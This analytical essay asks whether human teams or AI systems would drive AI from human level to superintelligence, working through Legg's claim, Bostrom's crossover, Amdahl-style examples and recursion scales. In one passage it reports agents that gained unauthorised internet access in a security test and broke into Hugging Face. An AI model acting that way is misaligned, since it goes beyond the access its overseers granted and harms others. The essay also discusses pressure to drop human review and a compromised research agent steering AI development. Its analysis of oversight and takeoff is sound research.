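# Whether people or the AI itself would take AI from human level to far above it

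## Shane Legg's claim and the question it answers

Recursive self-improvement is a loop in which AI systems improve AI, so that each improved system is better at making the next. Writers have discussed the idea since the 1960s, and many of them picture a machine that starts the loop by itself. In 2011 Shane Legg, a computer scientist who had co-founded the AI company DeepMind a year earlier, thought instead that once a machine was about as capable as a person, its builders would probably be the ones to make it far more capable than any person. He thought the machine would probably improve itself after that.

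Legg was answering a questionnaire about the risks of AI that Alexander Kruel emailed to researchers. Kruel posted their replies on the discussion site LessWrong. He asked how probable it was that a human-level AI would manage "to self-modify its way up to massive superhuman intelligence" within hours, within days or within five years. He specified that the AI would run at human speed and have a 100-gigabit internet connection, but he did not mention any people in the scenario.

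Legg gave no probabilities. He first objected that "human level" is "a rather vague term", because a machine will be better than people at some things and worse at others, and it matters a great deal which. He then wrote that he expected "the team of humans who understand how it works" to scale the machine up to something significantly superhuman, "rather than the machine itself". He thought the machine would then be likely to improve itself. On the speed of that self-improvement, he wrote that it "could be very fast, could be impossible".

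That short reply contains three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

- The team probably does the first scaling. This covers only the stretch from human level to significantly superhuman, and it is a judgement of what is more likely.
- The machine then probably improves itself. Legg was not denying recursive self-improvement. He placed its start later than Kruel's question did.
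- Nobody knows how fast self-improvement would go, and it may prove impossible. Legg's reason was that even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less intelligence from additional compute (the computation available to a system and its developers).

Someone can agree with Legg that people go first and still expect very rapid change afterwards, or expect the AI to take the lead early and then make slow progress.

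### The self-improving machine before Legg

The statistician I. J. Good wrote the best-known early version of the idea. In a passage later quoted in Vernor Vinge's *Technological Singularity*, Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century.

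"Unquestionably" is too strong for Good's argument. In an analysis of whether a program can improve itself without limit, J. S. Hall supposed that people could eventually build an artificial mind equal to their own, and that this mind could then build another at the same level. It does not follow that either the people or the machine could keep improving themselves indefinitely. Good's machine starts from a better position because it already surpasses its makers, but the process would still continue only if each generation found enough improvements.

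Good's intelligence explosion begins with a machine that is already far above the cleverest person. According to the abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), people build this first machine, while later ones "will all be designed by ultra-intelligent machines". This is close to Legg's order of events, but Good did not discuss a period in which a machine merely equals people and somebody has to take it further.

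Later writers retold Good's account with the machine improving itself. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, credited Good with proposing that machines would become "smart enough to make themselves smarter". Good had instead written about machines designing better machines.

The fullest version of the self-modifying machine is the "seed AI", a term coined by Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky 2002) defined it as an AI designed for "self-understanding, self-modification, and recursive self-improvement". Programmers would build a primitive but complete mind and give it access to its own code. The AI would use its intelligence to improve its parts, and better parts would make it more intelligent, so it might be able to improve the same parts again. Yudkowsky contrasted this with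 human culture, where knowledge accumulates quickly but the brains doing the work stay much the same. The process would continue only if each gain in intelligence let the AI find enough further improvements to reach the next gain.

LessWrong's *Seed AI* briefly defines a seed AI as a general AI that repeatedly rewrites its own source code "without human intervention", starting from minimal intelligence and reaching the human level or beyond. Kruel's question describes much the same thing, except that the machine starts at human level.

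Yudkowsky himself gave the programmers a much larger part. He described a series of stages. At first, the AI contributes no more than an optimising compiler, a program that makes code run faster without changing its design. Next, it can improve a few of its own components. Later it does a significant part of the work, but progress still depends almost entirely on the programmers' creativity. Later still, the AI and the programmers make roughly the same kinds of improvement, but the programmers are better at it or have more time. He expected the early part of this process to be "entirely dominated by the human programmers". He said he had no idea when progress could continue without people, or how fast it would go from there.

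Legg and Yudkowsky agreed that people would lead at first and that the speed of later progress was unknown. They differed on when AI would take the lead. Yudkowsky thought an AI might not need human-level general intelligence to beat people at programming, because it could have a specialized organ for code, comparable to the visual cortex, which people lack. He also called human equivalence "a chimera", since he saw no reason for AI development to linger at the human level.

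Legg could still be right if AI spent only a short time at human level, because a team of people could take a system from below that level to above it in one large step. His claim would be in more doubt if an AI became better than its programmers at AI research before it reached human level in other respects, because it might then be doing most of the work of improving itself by the time anyone called it human-level.

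### How people make and improve an AI system

Legg pointed out in the same interview that researchers in 2011 did not agree on how a human-level AI would work. The leading systems of 2026 are large neural networks, and the way people make them gives "scaling up" a fairly concrete meaning.

A neural network is a long series of arithmetic operations containing a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. Programmers write the code that arranges the operations, but training sets the weights. For a language model, the training program feeds the network text, compares its prediction of what comes next with the actual text, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this an enormous number of times. In later stages, the program strengthens behaviour that people or automatic checks have scored well, such as a correct solution to a mathematics problem. The developer then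 usually freezes the weights and runs many copies of the finished system.

A team that wants a more capable system can use more compute, which means more chips or more time on them. It can also collect more or better data, or change its methods, such as the structure of the network, the training procedure, or the way the system uses tools or works through a problem before answering. Most ideas for better methods need testing, so researchers train smaller networks with and without a change and compare the results before they risk an expensive run. These experiments also use compute, so without chips, even a brilliant researcher, human or AI, cannot find out which proposed improvements to a large model work.

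In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), including Legg, estimate that the compute a dollar buys has recently grown by a factor of about 1.5 a year, and spending on hardware by about 2.5. They also estimate that better algorithms have cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of about three each year. Multiplied together, these come to 11.25, which they round down to a tenfold yearly increase in "effective compute", a measure that counts a more efficient algorithm as if it were extra hardware. They warn that each factor is uncertain and that the true rate could be considerably higher or lower.

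On those figures, effective compute doubles about three and a half times a year, and roughly 1.6 of those doublings come from better algorithms. The rest come from cheaper chips and larger budgets, neither of which a program confined to rewriting its own code can directly change. Such a program could still have a large effect if it found better algorithms much faster than people do, but the people in Legg's scenario have more than one way to make a system stronger.

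Legg did not say in 2011 which of these he had in mind. Researchers often use "scaling" to mean only more compute and data, but his phrase could also include better methods. Genewein and colleagues list scaling, recursive improvement, new approaches to AI, and large collectives of AI agents as separate routes to superintelligence, and they allow that several could operate at once. Legg's earlier answer put scaling by people and improvement by the machine in sequence.

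### Editing oneself and building a successor

"The machine improves itself" can describe two different processes. A system might change its own code or weights and keep running in the changed form, as a seed AI would. Or it might help build another system, as Good's machines do. In that case the AI proposes methods, writes training code, prepares data or runs experiments, and a new training run then produces a successor, while the older system can remain unchanged.

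The successor version fits neural networks better. The code that runs a network is small compared with the weights, and rewriting it may make the system faster or cheaper to run without making it much more able. Most of the ability is in the weights, and the usual way to improve them is further training. That takes data and compute, and for the largest models it takes weeks or months, so the "hours" in Kruel's question are hard to picture for a system of this kind. An AI could make some changes more quickly without changing its weights, such as improving the software around it, keeping better notes, or using more compute on each problem. It is not known how far such changes could take a human-level system.

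Either process can be recursive if the improved system is better at making the next improvement, and either can involve people. Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that AI systems already help improve their successors by producing or selecting training data. If a team chose the goal and paid for the training run while an existing model wrote the code and prepared the data, it would be hard to credit the result to only one of Legg's two options, "the team" or "the machine itself".

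### "Human level" and Legg's forecasts

Legg's complaint about the term matters here because two machines with the same average ability across all tasks could differ greatly in how much they contribute to AI research. A machine that was excellent at programming and experimental design but poor at everyday planning might contribute a lot, while one with the opposite strengths might contribute almost nothing. Kruel dealt with this in another version of his questionnaire by asking about AI roughly as good as people at science, mathematics, engineering and programming, "or better, perhaps unevenly".

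In the 2011 interview, Legg gave human-level AI a 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2018, 50 per cent by 2028 and 90 per cent by 2050, assuming no global catastrophe halted progress. He told TIME in 2023 that he had first settled on 2028 more than two decades earlier, after reading a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and had not changed his mind.

By December 2025 Legg was distinguishing between two levels of artificial general intelligence (AGI), according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*. "Minimal AGI" was an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do, while "full AGI" would cover the whole range of human thought, including feats such as developing new scientific theories. He gave minimal AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 and expected full AGI three to six years after it. In September 2026 he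 was still "comfortable" with the 2028 figure and thought it premature to declare that AGI had arrived, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. In late November 2026 Inc. Russia reported second-hand that he had raised his probability of AGI by 2028 to 65 per cent.

The distinction between minimal and full AGI helps clarify his 2011 claim. Original AI research probably requires abilities closer to full AGI than to minimal AGI, although a machine with uneven abilities might have them early. The forecast gap of three to six years between the two is also hard to reconcile with a machine reaching minimal AGI and rewriting itself into a superintelligence within days. The forecast leaves open whether people or the AI would do the work in those years.

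Legg also gives little argument in the interview. He spent one sentence on why the team would go first, and the only reason it hints at is in the clause about people who understand how the machine works. He presumably meant that whoever understands a system is best placed to improve it, and that when a machine first reaches human level, the people who understand it are its builders. He didn't mention the team's control of computers and money, or how much the machine, as one more human-level researcher, would add to the staff who had just built it. The rest of the argument has to be reconstructed, starting with what would count as the team having done the scaling when AI already does part of its work.

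## What it means to drive progress

Choosing between Legg's two candidates, the team and the machine, requires comparing what each contributes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom offered the best-known way to do this in *Superintelligence* (2014).

### Bostrom's equation and the crossover

Bostrom describes the growth of an AI system's intelligence with a ratio:

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

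Optimisation power is the design effort that goes into making the system more intelligent, with better work counting for more. Recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. It can rise as researchers use up the easy improvements, or fall when one discovery makes others easier. If recalcitrance stays the same, doubling the effort doubles the rate of improvement. Bostrom calls the expression "merely qualitative" until someone specifies how to measure intelligence, effort and recalcitrance.

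He then splits optimisation power into three parts and adds them up:

total optimisation power = system + project + world

The system's part is whatever the AI contributes to its own improvement. The project's part is the work of the people building it. The world's part is outside work the project can use, such as better chips from the semiconductor industry or new methods from universities. Only current effort counts, so a project working in complete isolation would get almost nothing from the world on this measure, even though its computers, scientific concepts and trained staff all came from outside.

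The crossover is the point after which improvement is "mainly driven by the system's own actions". To reach it, the system must contribute more than the project and the rest of the world combined. If the project supplies 35 units of effort and the world 25, a system that supplies 40 is the largest contributor, but it would need to supply more than 60. Bostrom adds that the system must dominate "across all significant dimensions of improvement". He also allows that the crossover may not happen at a sharp moment, because a system could gradually overtake the outside researchers on one kind of task after another.

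This order of events is much like Legg's. When the system first matches an ordinary adult, most of the effort to improve it still comes from outside, and Bostrom expects that outside effort to grow as success attracts researchers and money. The system itself provides most of the effort only later, if it reaches the crossover at all. From then on, each gain in its ability adds to the effort behind the next gain.

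Oddly, under this measure a system can pass the crossover without becoming any more able. Suppose people outside the system supply 100 units of effort and the system supplies 50. If the company then lays off most of its researchers and the outside effort falls to 40, the system passes the crossover, even though total effort has dropped from 150 to 90. Hiring researchers speeds up progress but postpones the crossover.

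The answer also depends on what counts as "the system". Bostrom treats an AI that designs its successor as improving itself, and if two AI systems improve each other, he suggests treating them as parts of one larger system. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) asks what the "self" in "self-improvement" refers to. Nearly all of an AI company's progress could count as self-improvement if the system is the whole company, including its staff, but very little would if the system is a single trained network.

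Another problem with adding contributions together is that it assumes one can replace another. In the early 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat and his program Eurisko designed a fleet that won a war-game tournament. Lenat, whom Bostrom quotes in an endnote, split the credit about 60 to 40 in his own favour, but thought the significant point was that "neither party could have won alone". If he was right, taking away either one would have lost the tournament, however the credit was split.

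### Four meanings of "driving"

People use the word for at least four different things:

- Doing most of the work, such as writing code, running experiments and analysing results.
- Causing most of the speed, so that progress would slow down most if this contributor were absent.
- Choosing what to try, which includes setting goals, picking hypotheses and deciding which results count as a success.
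- Being able to stop the work, so that it cannot continue without one's consent.

Even without AI, different people or things can drive progress in different ways. In a genetics laboratory, students may do most of the work, while a new sequencing machine is the main reason it goes quickly. The head of the laboratory chooses the experiments, and the funder can end the project.

Salvaggio describes an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished machine-learning papers, without showing them the papers. The agents had to design experiments, run them and evaluate the results, and the papers' authors then graded their work. The agents could do the engineering, but they did badly at choosing hypotheses, using feedback and recognising that an approach had failed. In a team with agents like these, the AI could write almost all the code, but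 people would still have to decide what to try.

How fast a system searches and which options it can choose from can also vary separately, as a small experiment in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) illustrates. The experiment used programs that combine eight inputs through seven logical operators, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. A repair agent had to find the combination of operators that matched a hidden target. When the agent could change all seven operators, it could produce 2,187 different programs. Trying them blindly took 1,094 calls to a checker on average, while a search that remembered every counterexample took about 10. Both methods could reach the same programs. When the agent could change only four of the operators, it could produce only 81 programs, and a better search method would not have let it reach the rest.

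Lu's agent was a simple search procedure with no neural network. The count of calls also leaves out the guided search's work between checks, so it does not show a hundredfold saving in compute. Still, the search method determined how quickly the agent found a solution, while whoever set its permissions determined which solutions it could find.

"Causing most of the speed" is easy to confuse with causing most of a recent acceleration. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, estimated in November 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Salvaggio reports that METR attributed 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance, with substantial uncertainty. If the pace rose from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 0.8 of that increase, removing the new assistance would bring the pace down to 1.2. AI would have caused most of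 the acceleration but only 40 per cent of the current speed. AI's share of the current speed might be higher, because the earlier pace probably included some AI help.

The power to stop is the easiest of the four to hold without doing anything else. An electricity supplier could halt a training run without knowing what a neural network is. Conversely, a researcher could choose every experiment and still be unable to stop the company from continuing after she resigned.

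Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that for most of the field's history "humans drove every step" of AI development, and that the company is delegating a growing share of that work to AI. "Drove" here refers to who does the work. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports that Anthropic also sketched possible futures and considered the most likely to be one in which AI continues to speed up software engineering while people keep control of research and development. In that future, AI could drive progress by doing the work and perhaps by setting the speed, while people would drive it by making the choices.

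### A worked example

Suppose a research project would take people 100 days, and that its tasks must all come one after another. AI can take over tasks that would have filled 80 of those days, and it does them ten times as fast. People do the rest at their usual speed. The AI's part then takes 8 days and the people's part takes 20, so the project takes 28 days in total. The speed-up is

1 ÷ (0.2 + 0.08) ≈ 3.6

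Each further increase in the AI's speed would help less. Even if its part took no time, the people's 20 days would remain, so the speed-up could never exceed a factor of 5. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much a program gains from extra processors.

There are several reasonable ways to say who drives this project, and they disagree.

| Measure | People | AI |
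|---|---|---|
| Share of the tasks, in human working time | 20% | 80% |
| Share of the 28 days | 71% | 29% |
| Loss of speed if this party leaves | 100% | 72% |
| Gain in speed if this party works twice as fast | 56% | 17% |

The AI does four-fifths of the work. Removing it would cut the pace from 3.6 to 1, while removing the people would stop the project, because nobody would do the remaining fifth. These losses add up to more than 100 per cent, so they cannot be shares of a single total. Speeding up the people would also increase the pace more than speeding up the AI would.

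This project has not reached the crossover under Bostrom's full definition. The AI supplies most of the work, but the definition also requires it to dominate across all the significant dimensions of improvement, and it contributes nothing to one-fifth of the tasks.

However, the removal test can exaggerate the importance of people. If the AI did 99 per cent of the tasks, the speed-up would be about 9.2, but the project would still stop without the people who did the last 1 per cent. If the AI then learned to do those tasks too, the speed-up would rise only to 10, but removing the people would no longer have any effect.

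The reason the AI leaves some tasks to people also matters. If it cannot do them at all, the project stops when the people leave, but if it can do them at a tenth of human speed, the same project would take 208 days, about twice as long as people working alone would need. An AI that does the remaining tasks badly may therefore be a poor researcher but still able to continue without people.

Real research is also less sequential. People could start on a second project while the AI worked on the first. With enough independent projects, a team could finish one every 20 days, five times the original rate, limited only by the people's time. A faster AI then wouldn't raise that rate until it took over more of the people's tasks.

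### Where published scales draw the line

Several publications from the autumn of 2026 grade AI systems' role in AI development, mostly by what the systems decide and less by how much work they do.

Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, drew the simplest distinction, between weak and strong recursion, in a November 2026 post on Hyperdimensional. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to making more and better versions of itself, as when smiths used iron to make more iron and railways carried the materials for new railways. Strong recursion, which Ball thinks has never happened, requires a technology that can "autonomously plan and execute" the work of creating its next version, which would make it a driver of progress rather than a tool. Ball applied this distinction to METR's finding about well-specified tasks by asking who specifies them. He suspects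 that human researchers often do, following objectives that managers and executives set. He therefore saw strong evidence of weak recursion at Anthropic and almost none of strong recursion.

Ball's question is a good one, but his category of weak recursion is very wide. It would group an AI system that proposes 50 experiments and lets a researcher pick one with iron, even though the system contributes to the choice and iron has no part in deciding how a smith will use it. Ball thinks even weak recursion could bring faster progress over the coming year than anything so far. His employer also has an interest in the distinction, because he uses it to argue against a ban on using AI to improve AI.

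*Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development* (Sarma, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), published by the American research organisation RAND, provides a taxonomy of such activity. It reports that AI already automates significant parts of AI research, but that no disclosed system "sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors". A system might do only one of these, either designing an excellent successor to a human specification or setting a sensible agenda that people then carry out. Ball's strong recursion requires both planning and execution, so such a system would not qualify.

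Sarma and colleagues also identified three quantities that the leading AI companies do not report systematically. The first is the share of research that AI automates, which would help to show who does the work. The second is the amount of compute used for AI-directed experiments, which bears on who chooses what to try. The third is the extent to which improvements trace back to AI-generated ideas. This would come closer to showing what AI causes, although a company would still have to estimate how soon its researchers would have found the same ideas.

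*The Last AI Built by Humans*, a preprint by researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory and other institutions, sets out five levels of AI self-improvement. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, an AI at the lowest level carries out improvement procedures that human engineers designed. Next, it begins to choose how to upgrade itself. Later, it determines what new information or experience it needs and adapts after its release. At the top level, it keeps refining the methods for improving AI. An improvement counts only if it lasts beyond a single task and passes to successor systems, so a chatbot that corrects one of its answers does not qualify.

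This scale has no single line between tool and driver. The clearest candidate is the step from carrying out a procedure to choosing one, which comes much earlier than Ball's strong recursion. Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?* says that people still largely lead development at the lower levels, and that the preprint, posted in September 2026, has not been peer reviewed.

A high level need not mean a large effect on progress. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper about skills for robots, cites what appears to be the same scale and places its own system at the first three levels. The system's improvement loop changes an external artifact while the underlying model stays frozen. As a useful safeguard, the paper calls a gain self-improvement only when it is measured against a control version. None of the three scales includes such a comparison, which is needed to tell how much of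 the speed of progress the AI caused.

In the worked example, people do a fifth of the tasks. The speed-up is 3.6 whichever tasks those are, but the AI's place on these scales depends on them. If people set the goals and choose the experiments, the AI stays at the lowest of the five levels and on the weak side of Ball's line. If they only install hardware and fix cables, the AI might be choosing its own upgrades and setting the agenda.

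*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree. It uses the term "loop closure" for the extent to which a system generates its own tasks, obtains feedback, proposes and selects updates, and commits the changes without outside intervention. This definition breaks "choosing what to try" into smaller steps that different parties can control. An AI might propose every update while people select among them, or people might set the tasks and let an automatic test select the updates.

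### When people approve whatever the AI recommends

In a hypothetical company, an AI system proposes every experiment, writes the code, reads the results and recommends the next training run. A committee of researchers must approve each step, but it approves whatever the AI recommends.

The AI is doing most of the work. It also chooses what to try, since the committee approves whatever it recommends. The committee can still stop the work by refusing to sign.

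Who causes the speed of progress depends on how one imagines removing the committee. If its members leave but the rule requiring their approval remains, everything stops. If the company replaces them with a program that always approves, the same experiments happen a little sooner. Such a program could not have replaced the people in the worked example, who did a fifth of the tasks.

Bostrom's measure would probably put this company past the crossover, because a signature adds almost no design effort. Under the RAND criterion, the AI sets the research agenda in practice. *Evolutionary Safety* seems to give a different answer, since a loop that waits for human approval is not fully closed. Ball's definition is hard to apply, because it is unclear whether a system acts "autonomously" when people formally approve each step. But he says that people should remain in control "not just in name but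 in actual fact", which suggests that he would not consider the committee's approval enough.

It would be difficult to know that a committee was behaving like this. A high approval rate does not prove it, because careful reviewers who receive 1,000 good proposals should approve all of them, just as reviewers who read none would. A company could test for this by secretly adding 20 proposals with known flaws. If the reviewers reject most of these, their approval affects what happens, but if they accept all 20, it probably does not. Even a good result would be reassuring only about the kinds of flaw the testers knew how to plant, and a system far better at research than its reviewers might make other kinds of mistakes.

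People can follow recommendations and still keep control. Company boards approve most of what a chief executive proposes, but they can still dismiss her. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue similarly in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that delegation alone does not establish a permanent loss of human influence, because people may keep effective decision rights, the option of replacing the system, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The committee's equivalent would be a real ability to refuse a recommendation, consult a different adviser or change the approval process.

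The arrangement would also give anyone who could tamper with the AI a lot of influence. Sarma and colleagues warn that an attacker who compromised a company's internal research agent could subtly influence the development of future AI systems. If the committee approved whatever the agent recommended, the attacker would in effect choose the experiments, even though the official record would show human approval at every step.

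This case raises a difficulty for Legg's claim in particular, because his claim depends on the team understanding the machine. If a committee approves proposals it cannot assess, his reason for expecting the team to do the scaling no longer applies, even if the committee consists of the same people who built the original system.

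## Why the team might scale the system first

A team that no longer fully understood its machine might still do most of the scaling, because it would have other advantages over a newly built human-level AI. The case for Legg's order of events is stronger if it doesn't rest on the team's understanding alone. Four further premises would support it:

1. One human-level system adds only one worker to a team of hundreds. Legg did not say this, though Hall (2007), in *Self-improving AI*, had argued something similar.
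2. The team holds the chips, the money and the permissions that any large improvement needs. This is a reconstruction from the way companies build AI.
3. The team can immediately push further the methods that brought the system to human level. Legg's phrase "scale it up" suggests that he had this in mind, but he did not argue for it.
4. AI that is mediocre at improving AI will arrive before AI that is great at it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made this argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018).

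The premises are independent, and they support different senses of "driving". For example, the size of the team bears on who does most of the work, and control of the chips bears on who can stop that work.

### One worker among hundreds

In 2007 it was reasonable to expect one machine to run one mind. Hall estimated that only the world's ten or so most powerful supercomputers could run a human-level AI. Even if someone paid to dedicate IBM's Blue Gene to the job, it would only approximate one normal human intelligence. He expected the early software to be incomplete and full of bugs, and the first human-level AIs to be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". Such an AI would add nothing to AI research until somebody improved it.

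Hall also doubted that one good artificial researcher would be enough. An individual can get stuck in a mistaken way of thinking, while a scientific community tries many approaches and eventually finds one that works. He concluded that AIs would have to advance from ordinary human level to the level of research scientists, and form a community, before each improvement could lead to further ones without limit. Good's argument, which the philosopher Chalmers treats as the basic one in *The Singularity*, starts with a machine already above every person, whereas Hall was describing the progress before that point. He did not say who would make the early improvements, but a machine with the skills of a truck driver could hardly make them itself.

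The obvious reply is that software can be copied, a point Hall made himself. In an interview, Kruel asked him how hard it would be to get from an AI as good as people at science and programming to one that was substantially better. Hall suggested making 20,000 copies and organising them like Google or Apple, and said the difficulty was economic rather than technical.

Copying changes the arithmetic quickly. Suppose a laboratory employs 1,000 researchers, and count each copy of the AI as worth some number of them. The copies then supply the following shares of the laboratory's total research effort:

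| Copies running | Each worth a tenth of a researcher | Each worth one researcher | Each worth ten researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 100,000 | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |

A copy might be worth ten researchers because it works ten times as fast, or a tenth of one because somebody has to correct most of its work. With a single copy, the premise holds in every column. With 1,000 copies, whether it holds depends on how good and how fast they are, and with 100,000 the AI does nearly all the work even if each copy is a poor researcher. These are shares of effort, and 100,000 copies would not necessarily make progress 101 times as fast, because researchers duplicate one another's work and have to wait for the same chips.

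In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) estimate that a single leading developer could run enough copies of an AI to equal "at least millions of top human researchers". The AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio co-wrote the paper, as did staff of OpenAI and Anthropic.

Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI has enough computing capacity to generate about 10 trillion of them a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced an average of about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours. If each run counts as one researcher's working day, dividing 10 trillion by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers. This figure could be off by about ten times in either direction, so the range is 2 million to 200 million.

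Chan and colleagues state one large assumption, that an AI with expert-level research ability would cost about as much to run as today's systems. The division rests on two more. One is that all the capacity goes to research, with none left for paying customers. The other is that matching a top researcher's day of work would take as much text as existing models wrote during the runs. Those models were not top researchers, and a better system might need to think for much longer. Chan and colleagues also note that a huge number of mediocre researchers may be unable to replace one genius.

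The premise holds only if the number of AI researchers is far below 20 million, but the assumptions needed to get there are not absurd. Suppose the first human-level system costs 1,000 times as much to run as today's systems for the same day's work, and the company gives it 1 per cent of its capacity. The 20 million researchers would become 200, and the laboratory's 1,000 people would still supply five-sixths of the effort. If running costs are the same as today's, 1 per cent of capacity is enough for 200,000 copies, and people supply only about half a per cent of the effort. The premise therefore depends mainly on how expensive the first human-level system is to run, which nobody knows yet.

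Starting 100,000 copies could itself count as scaling the system up. William Uther, an AI researcher who also answered Kruel, asked whether a laboratory of 50 researchers has more than human-level intelligence and, if so, why there had been no "research lab singularity", in which laboratories design ever smarter laboratories. Legg's claim depends on a similar question about AIs. If a well-organised collective of human-level AIs is significantly superhuman, the team can reach that level just by making copies, and Legg is right almost trivially. Otherwise, the copies will do most of the research that leads to a superhuman system, and he is wrong about who does the work.

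The second answer seems more likely. A collective of ordinary researchers can produce more than any one person, but it may still miss ideas that none of its members would have. Its size alone would not put it far above the best people at most intellectual work.

### Chips, money and permissions

In Kruel's question, the AI had a fast internet connection. Uther replied that he had been connected to the internet for years and was not superhuman yet. David Plaisted, a computer scientist, thought that self-improvement on this scale would require robots that could build hardware or modify their own, which he believed was a long way off.

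A human-level neural network would need a great many chips to train a successor, and it starts with none. Like a new employee, it can suggest an expensive experiment but cannot approve one. The team can meanwhile hire more people, buy more chips and decide how many of each to give the system.

The team may give the AI a lot of chips, because that could be very profitable. According to Transformer's 2025 article *When AI starts writing itself*, Meta reportedly offered leading researchers signing bonuses of $100 million. A company willing to pay that much for one person would have good reason to give chips to an AI that did similar work. Tom Davidson, who studies AI progress at the research organisation Forethought, told Transformer that fewer than a hundred top researchers might be behind the biggest innovations. Transformer concluded that the advantage of automating first creates "major incentives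 to take humans out of the loop".

The incentive to remove human review grows as the AI gets faster. Suppose an AI takes seven hours to design and run an experiment, and a person then takes seven hours to review the result before the next one can begin. Removing the review doubles the number of experiments. If the AI later needs only one hour, removing the review cuts each cycle from eight hours to one, allowing eight times as many experiments. The company could compromise by doing one seven-hour review after every ten experiments. Ten experiments would then take 17 hours instead of 80, which gives more than half of the gain in pace from removing review entirely.

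A rival that reviewed less would therefore pull ahead, at least until an unreviewed mistake lost it more time than it had saved. This is a serious objection to the idea that people will keep choosing what to try, but a weaker one to the claim that they will scale the system first. A company would probably let an AI run small experiments long before it let one commit months of the company's computing capacity to a training run, and it would want to see good results at each step. During that period, the team would decide what share of the resources the system gets.

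Permissions can also fail. Chan and colleagues describe a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents gained unauthorised internet access during a security test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and obtained private information. This falls far short of obtaining the chips for a large training run, but it weakens any argument that assumes a system will use only what its developers give it.

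### Pushing the methods that already worked

Richard Loosemore, another AI researcher in Kruel's series, gave the simplest version of the third premise. He expected substantially better AI to follow the first human-level system immediately, because at the very least "we could simply increase the clock speed". By "we" he meant people, who wouldn't need a new idea to do this. Eray Ozkural, a computer scientist, thought even less effort would be enough, because an AI that people merely moved to newer computers would be 20 to 30 times as fast as a person within five years.

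Hall had made the same forecast for a longer period. Ten years after the first human-level AI, he wrote, the same program on a machine that cost the same would work 1,000 times as fast as a person. It could read a book in a second, take a college course in ten minutes and produce a lifetime's intellectual output in a couple of weeks.

Hardware has fallen short of these forecasts. Legg and his colleagues estimated in 2026 that a dollar buys about 1.5 times as much compute each year, which compounds to about 8 times in five years and 58 times in ten. Better software has more than made up the difference. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of running a language model at a given level of performance has fallen between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task, though part of that fall comes from cheaper hardware.

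But making the system faster would not necessarily make it more intelligent. Hall distinguished speed from the ability to keep learning new kinds of things, and Ozkural warned that an exponential gain in speed might bring only a linear gain in intelligence. To reach a level far above the best people, the team would probably also have to make the system more capable, which it could do by training a larger model or training the existing one further. Large training runs can take three months or more. Chan and colleagues mention repeated further training as a possible way to avoid them, but say it is unclear how far this can go.

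The team may also have little room left to scale quickly by the time it reaches human level. If it trained its first human-level system with a tenth of its chips, it could try a run ten times as large as soon as it had freed the rest. If it had already used all of them, it would have to wait for more. On the 2026 estimates, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold a year, which together with cheaper compute multiplies the available compute by 3.75 a year. At that rate, a tenfold increase would take about 21 months.

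Ideas also tend to become harder to find. Chan and colleagues point out that in computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, keeping up the same rate of progress has required many more researchers over time.

Hard steps would slow down both the team and the machine, so difficulty alone would not give the machine a larger share of the credit. Its share would grow if it were better than people at finding the remaining improvements. A delay would also favor the machine, because the price of running the existing system could fall about 45-fold during a 21-month wait, even at the slow end of the estimates, and the company could run many more copies. Those copies might do most of the remaining research, although the team would still have started the process.

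### Mediocre before great

The idea that AI will gradually become useful for AI research came up in a late 2008 debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that one AI project might go from below human level to far above it in weeks or even hours, leaving the rest of the world behind. He thought earlier progress was a poor guide because human brains had not improved along with human knowledge.

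Hanson asked readers to imagine a company called UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools and tells investors that it will soon outgrow the world economy. He asked what evidence would make this claim believable. A real example in the debate was the laboratory of Douglas Engelbart, the inventor of the computer mouse, which used its own inventions to develop further ones in the 1960s. Its work was influential, but it did not take over the computer industry. Yudkowsky replied that better tools had sped up only a small part of the work, because the engineers still had to think with the same brains.

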